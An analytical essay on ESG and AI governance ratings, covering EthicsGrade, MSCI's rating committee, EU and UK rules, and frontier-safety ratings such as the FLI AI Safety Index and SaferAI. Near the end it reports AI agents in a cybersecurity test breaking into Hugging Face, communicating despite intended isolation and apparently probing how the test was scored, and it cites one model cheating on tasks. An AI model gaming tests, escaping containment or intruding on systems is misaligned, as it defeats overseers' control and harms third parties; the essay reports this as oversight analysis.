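Investors would worry less about raters' disagreements over measurement if they could assume that every rater was trying to be accurate. Whether a rater tries to be accurate depends partly on who its customers are.

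Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, so they can approach several agencies and choose the most favourable, a practice known as ratings shopping. This gives each agency a reason to be generous. Berg and colleagues write that ESG raters avoid this problem because investors pay them. A rater that sells advice to the companies it grades has a more direct conflict of interest. If it gives a poor grade to a company it has advised on governance, it is criticising its own advice and annoying a customer.

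A rater's ownership can bring such conflicts back even when investors pay for its ESG ratings. In 2019, Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM. Both buyers sell credit ratings to companies, so a harsh ESG rating from one part of the group could upset a valuable client of another.

Investors also want grades to be stable, not just accurate. Many funds can only hold companies with certain grades, so a grade change can force them to trade, which costs money. A working paper by Berg and three other researchers, *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, argues that MSCI has kept its grades artificially stable for this reason.

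MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) explains that an MSCI committee reviews some of the changes the firm's model proposes, for example when a company would move two or more grades or when an analyst thinks the model is wrong. The researchers reconstructed the scores that about 16,000 companies a year would have received between 2014 and 2022 if MSCI had followed its published method. The actual scores clustered just short of the boundaries between letter grades, and the reconstructed scores did not. The researchers concluded that the committee was holding companies back from the boundaries. Of 129,702 annual ratings that went through a committee reassessment, 24.3% ended in a new letter grade, with 20,588 upgrades and 10,944 downgrades.

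MSCI (2026) had already rejected the paper's claims in May. It said that the researchers had not fully replicated its scoring and had ignored a change of method in 2020. It added that the committee steps in only in limited, defined cases, that clients can see the unadjusted scores, and that at least 25% of its ratings change each year. It also published the current scores of about 9,000 companies, which show no systematic bunching at the boundaries.

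The two sides give nearly the same figure for how often grades change, 24.3% and "at least 25%". They disagree about how often grades would change without the committee, which neither figure measures. MSCI's chart from 2026 doesn't establish what happened between 2014 and 2022, and the firm says it found and addressed historical patterns "where" they occurred.

Its complaint about the reconstruction is more serious. Errors in the reconstruction would tend to blur the scores and could hide bunching that was present before the committee saw them. The researchers would then be blaming the committee for bunching that came from the model. If MSCI's records of unadjusted scores go back far enough, anyone with access to them could test this directly.

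The researchers also claim that MSCI moved its scores towards its rivals' scores. Another rater rewrote its historical scores in 2020, and MSCI's earlier adjustments matched the original scores better than the rewritten ones. MSCI replies that its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores. Both could be right if MSCI and the other rater were reacting to the same news.

The evidence from share prices is ambiguous as well. Shares in companies that MSCI downgraded fell by an average of 2.8% over the next year, while shares in companies whose downgrades the committee had apparently suppressed showed no such fall. The researchers think that suppression kept bad news from the market, but the same pattern would appear if the committee were good at spotting undeserved downgrades.

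### EthicsGrade's customers

EthicsGrade sold to investors too. A-Team Insight described the company's product as assessments fed into financial institutions' databases. The public got the headline grades free. Radclyffe told TechRound that most firms in EthicsGrade's position didn't do this, but that he wanted consumers, journalists and academics to be able to compare Toyota with Tesla, for example. Free grades also let a company or a critic challenge a mistake without first buying the data.

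This arrangement gave EthicsGrade little reason to flatter the companies it rated, but it may have encouraged it to cover too many of them. An investor with shares in thousands of companies has limited use for grades on 300, which could explain why EthicsGrade expanded its coverage so quickly.

Personalised ratings tempt clients too, because an investor could shop for lenient weights as companies shop for lenient credit raters. A fund that already owns Company A can choose the privacy campaigner's weights and advertise a score of 68, instead of the 52 that the pension fund's weights produce. A rater could discourage this by making clients publish their weights beside any score they advertise.

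If EthicsGrade sold its later questionnaire-answering software to companies it was still grading, it had a conflict of interest too, because a rater should want candid answers and the software's customers want good grades. It is unclear whether the two businesses overlapped, or whether EthicsGrade sold anything else to the companies it rated.

Radclyffe also had a personal interest in the ratings market. The 2023 review of the ALTAI questionnaire, which he co-wrote, recommended independent auditors and rating schemes while he was running a firm that stood to gain from them. The review's objection to companies assessing themselves doesn't depend on who makes it. But his interest is a reason to be more careful with the proposed remedy, since regulators could also inspect companies directly.

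### Rules for ESG raters

In 2024 the European Union adopted a regulation on ESG ratings that was due to apply from July 2026. It requires raters to prevent or manage conflicts of interest and to disclose them. The legal entity that issues the ratings may not also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits, but another company in its group may. It is less clear whether software that drafts questionnaire answers would count as consulting.

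Britain is moving more slowly. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published final rules in November 2026. Wraight's (2026) *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* reports that raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The rules cover transparency, governance, conflicts of interest, and how raters deal with users and the companies they rate. The FCA's research had found demand for such rules, with 48% of users concerned about transparency and many worried about conflicts of interest, according to ESG Today's *FCA Releases New Proposed Rules to Regulate ESG Ratings Providers*.

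A firm like EthicsGrade would probably fall under one regime or the other. In 2023, Grady described it as based in Amsterdam. The British rules apply to ratings likely to influence an investment decision, and Wraight notes that they cover a UK-based rater even if it gives its ratings away. Global Relay warns that the British regime also matters to firms whose scores aren't marketed as ratings, so calling a product an AI governance index may not exempt the firm.

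Some of the British requirements would have improved EthicsGrade's ratings. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says the FCA's draft rules required raters to let companies correct factual errors. British Airways, which lost its mark in 2022 over an expired link, could have used such a right to send a new link. But the FCA doesn't prescribe a rating method. Two authorised raters could still give Company A 80 and 40 for privacy, though each would have to be more open about how it reached its mark.

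## What such ratings can show about frontier AI risk

A rater could follow every British and European rule and still overlook the AI risks that worry some researchers most. These risks come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act against the people in charge of them. Nobody seems to have criticised EthicsGrade on this ground, but ratings like EthicsGrade's are weak here because they grade companies instead of models, mainly serve investors, and rely on what companies publish.

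### What a company grade leaves out

A company's policies can stay the same while one of its models gains a dangerous ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic could have had the same boards and principles the day before it trained Mythos. EthicsGrade sometimes graded parts of a company separately, but it gave four very different Microsoft divisions the same score.

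A company's investors also bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year, or 1% of the total. A rating that measured only the risk to the company's investors would ignore the other 99%. Investors who own shares across the whole economy would care more, because the accident would hurt their other holdings too.

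EthicsGrade looked beyond investors by giving companies credit for consulting customers, staff and other stakeholders. But the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have dealt with the company that built the AI model, and no company would think to consult them.

Dangerous abilities and misbehaviour usually show up first in tests and in a developer's internal use of its models, which outsiders rarely see. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that frontier developers are disclosing less, and that independent testing doesn't always confirm what they report.

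### Radclyffe on safety and ethics

Radclyffe doesn't seem to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The white paper he wrote with Nodell in 2020 treats AI safety in general as a technical domain separate from ethics, and its matrix rewards companies that keep the two apart. The paper also faults the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, for drawing its ethics experts from AI research.

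Radclyffe and Nodell's reason is that technical standards can cover how to reduce bias in CV-scanning software, but not whether a company should use such software at all. Similarly, engineers can estimate the chance that a frontier model will help someone make a weapon, but their training doesn't prepare them to decide what chance is acceptable. Developers have mostly left that question open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 developers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the policies use words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

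Rewarding companies for the separation itself is harder to defend. Whether to use a CV scanner depends partly on how much bias the engineers could not remove, and whether to release a frontier model depends on its test results. An ethics board that never hears from the safety team could approve a model without knowing that it had failed a test. A company can avoid this by keeping the two bodies separate and having the safety team report to the board, but then a rater should check the reporting line.

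By 2023 Radclyffe had gone some way towards including safety in the rating. His review of the ALTAI questionnaire lists safety among the main risks of AI. Radclyffe and colleagues warn that safety problems, such as self-driving car crashes and discrimination caused by biased data, are largely invisible to industry until they appear suddenly. They still want ethics to cover more than safety. They argue that a social network can comply with the law and work as its engineers intended while damaging its users' mental health.

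They also criticise ALTAI for ignoring how dangerous a system is. An AI system that allocates airline seats needs much less governance than one that controls the flight, so they want risk weighting built into the score. For example, a hypothetical airline might score 90 for governing each of nine booking systems but only 30 for its flight-control system. The plain average is 84, which would have been an A from EthicsGrade. If flight control counts 50 times as much as each booking system, the average falls to 39.

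This is an improvement, and it answers part of the complaint about grading whole companies. It works for the airline because everyone knows which system flies the plane. But a developer may not know how dangerous a frontier model is until someone tests it, so a rater can't choose the weight from the company's policies. A rater who used last year's weight for a new model could be badly wrong.

In their review, Radclyffe and his co-authors also see "little excuse" for less than maximum scores from large technology companies when AI is central to their business and reaches many people. No frontier developer comes close to the maximum in the ratings designed for frontier developers.

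### Ratings made for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers twice a year. For its July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Marks were lowest for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

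The Index has some outcome measures, including safety benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. For much of the rest, the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, for instance, because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

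Companies also gain from cooperating, as they did with EthicsGrade. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give the experts more to reward. The gap between fifth and sixth place was small, though, with Z.ai, which answered, scoring 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scoring 0.87.

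Unlike Radclyffe's approach, the Index is not neutral about values. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer that considered the call carefully and rejected it would lose credit. The white paper's complaint about experts still partly applies, since at least five of the seven graders are AI researchers. They are well qualified to judge a company's tests, but have no more expertise than other people in deciding how much risk the public should bear.

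Stelling and colleagues describe a narrower rating by SaferAI, another nonprofit. It covers only the safety frameworks in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scores each framework on 65 criteria and gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

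Five developers appear in both ratings:

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |

SaferAI and the Institute rank the companies in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind. They agree more than ESG raters usually do, but their ratings aren't independent, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its domains. The ratings also date from different times, and SaferAI updated its own in July 2026.

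SaferAI acknowledges the limits of rating companies on their written frameworks. Its researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, despite having committed to share its test results. A company can also get credit for promising an outside audit and then choose a weak auditor. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

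California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This resembles Radclyffe's idea of judging companies by their own standards, and both give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. The law may not have influenced these changes, since some of the companies cited what competitors might do.

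Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is simpler and measures only how much developers disclose about their models, so critics can hardly fault it for confusing disclosure with safety. A developer that fully described a dangerous model could in principle score well. According to Stanford HAI, transparency rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, so outside raters had less information as models were becoming more capable.

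### Testing models and looking inside companies

Other organisations test the models instead of rating company policies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has separate reports on 78 model releases. For example, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon also cheated in 8% of runs on ordinary tasks.

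These figures describe a particular model's behaviour, which no EthicsGrade score did, but they need interpreting too. If every attempt had the same independent 5.7% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. And a test of a released model provides little evidence about how its developer used it before release.

Two developers have let outsiders look at that. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential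 information and ask for delays.

This access let METR report in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating, something a reader of published policies would have missed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up.

Inside assessors come closer than EthicsGrade did to the independent audit that Radclyffe and his co-authors wanted. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The assessors also don't produce grades on a common scale, so an investor who wants to compare ten developers would still need a rating.

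### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated and worked together. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

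EthicsGrade had probably stopped grading companies by then, but its published criteria can still be applied to the case. One criterion was whether any body could veto a project on ethical grounds. That same month, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, so a careful rater might well have deducted marks. Another criterion was whether people had a simple way to raise a concern, which could matter if an engineer had doubts about the test. Low marks on either would have been a sign that OpenAI's controls were weak, but would not have shown what might go wrong.

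EthicsGrade also graded cybersecurity. Such criteria usually measure how well a company keeps intruders out, but in this case the intruder was the company's own software. No published criterion covered whether a test environment could contain its agents, or whether anyone monitored their messages to each other. Even if one had, a researcher couldn't have found the answer on OpenAI's website.

The specialist rating came closer to identifying the problem. The Institute also told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. Yet it gave OpenAI the highest score of any developer for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its testing. The break-in began in a test. The experts could see that OpenAI tested many things, but they apparently could not see how safely it ran the tests.

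The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Even if the attack was foreseeable, much of the evidence was probably inside OpenAI, where an assessor with access to the test systems might have found it.

### Companies that use AI but don't build it

Few of the companies that EthicsGrade graded could have caused such an incident, because most were businesses such as banks, airlines and dating apps, which use AI but do not build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute covers nine developers and SaferAI covers 12, so investors cannot use either set of ratings to assess HSBC or British Airways.

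A bank's AI is more likely to refuse loans unfairly, leak customers' data or make a mistake that nobody is responsible for correcting. Radclyffe's questions are much better suited to these risks, because it matters who decided to use the system, whether they listened to the people it affects, and whether somebody can switch it off. The harm also falls largely on customers and staff, who can complain, sue or leave, so the bank's investors have more reason to care about it.

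These companies still take on some frontier risk when they buy a model from a developer and give it access to their systems. Governance raters could cover this risk by asking which model a company uses, what the model is allowed to do without a person's approval, and whether anyone there looked at independent test results before choosing it.
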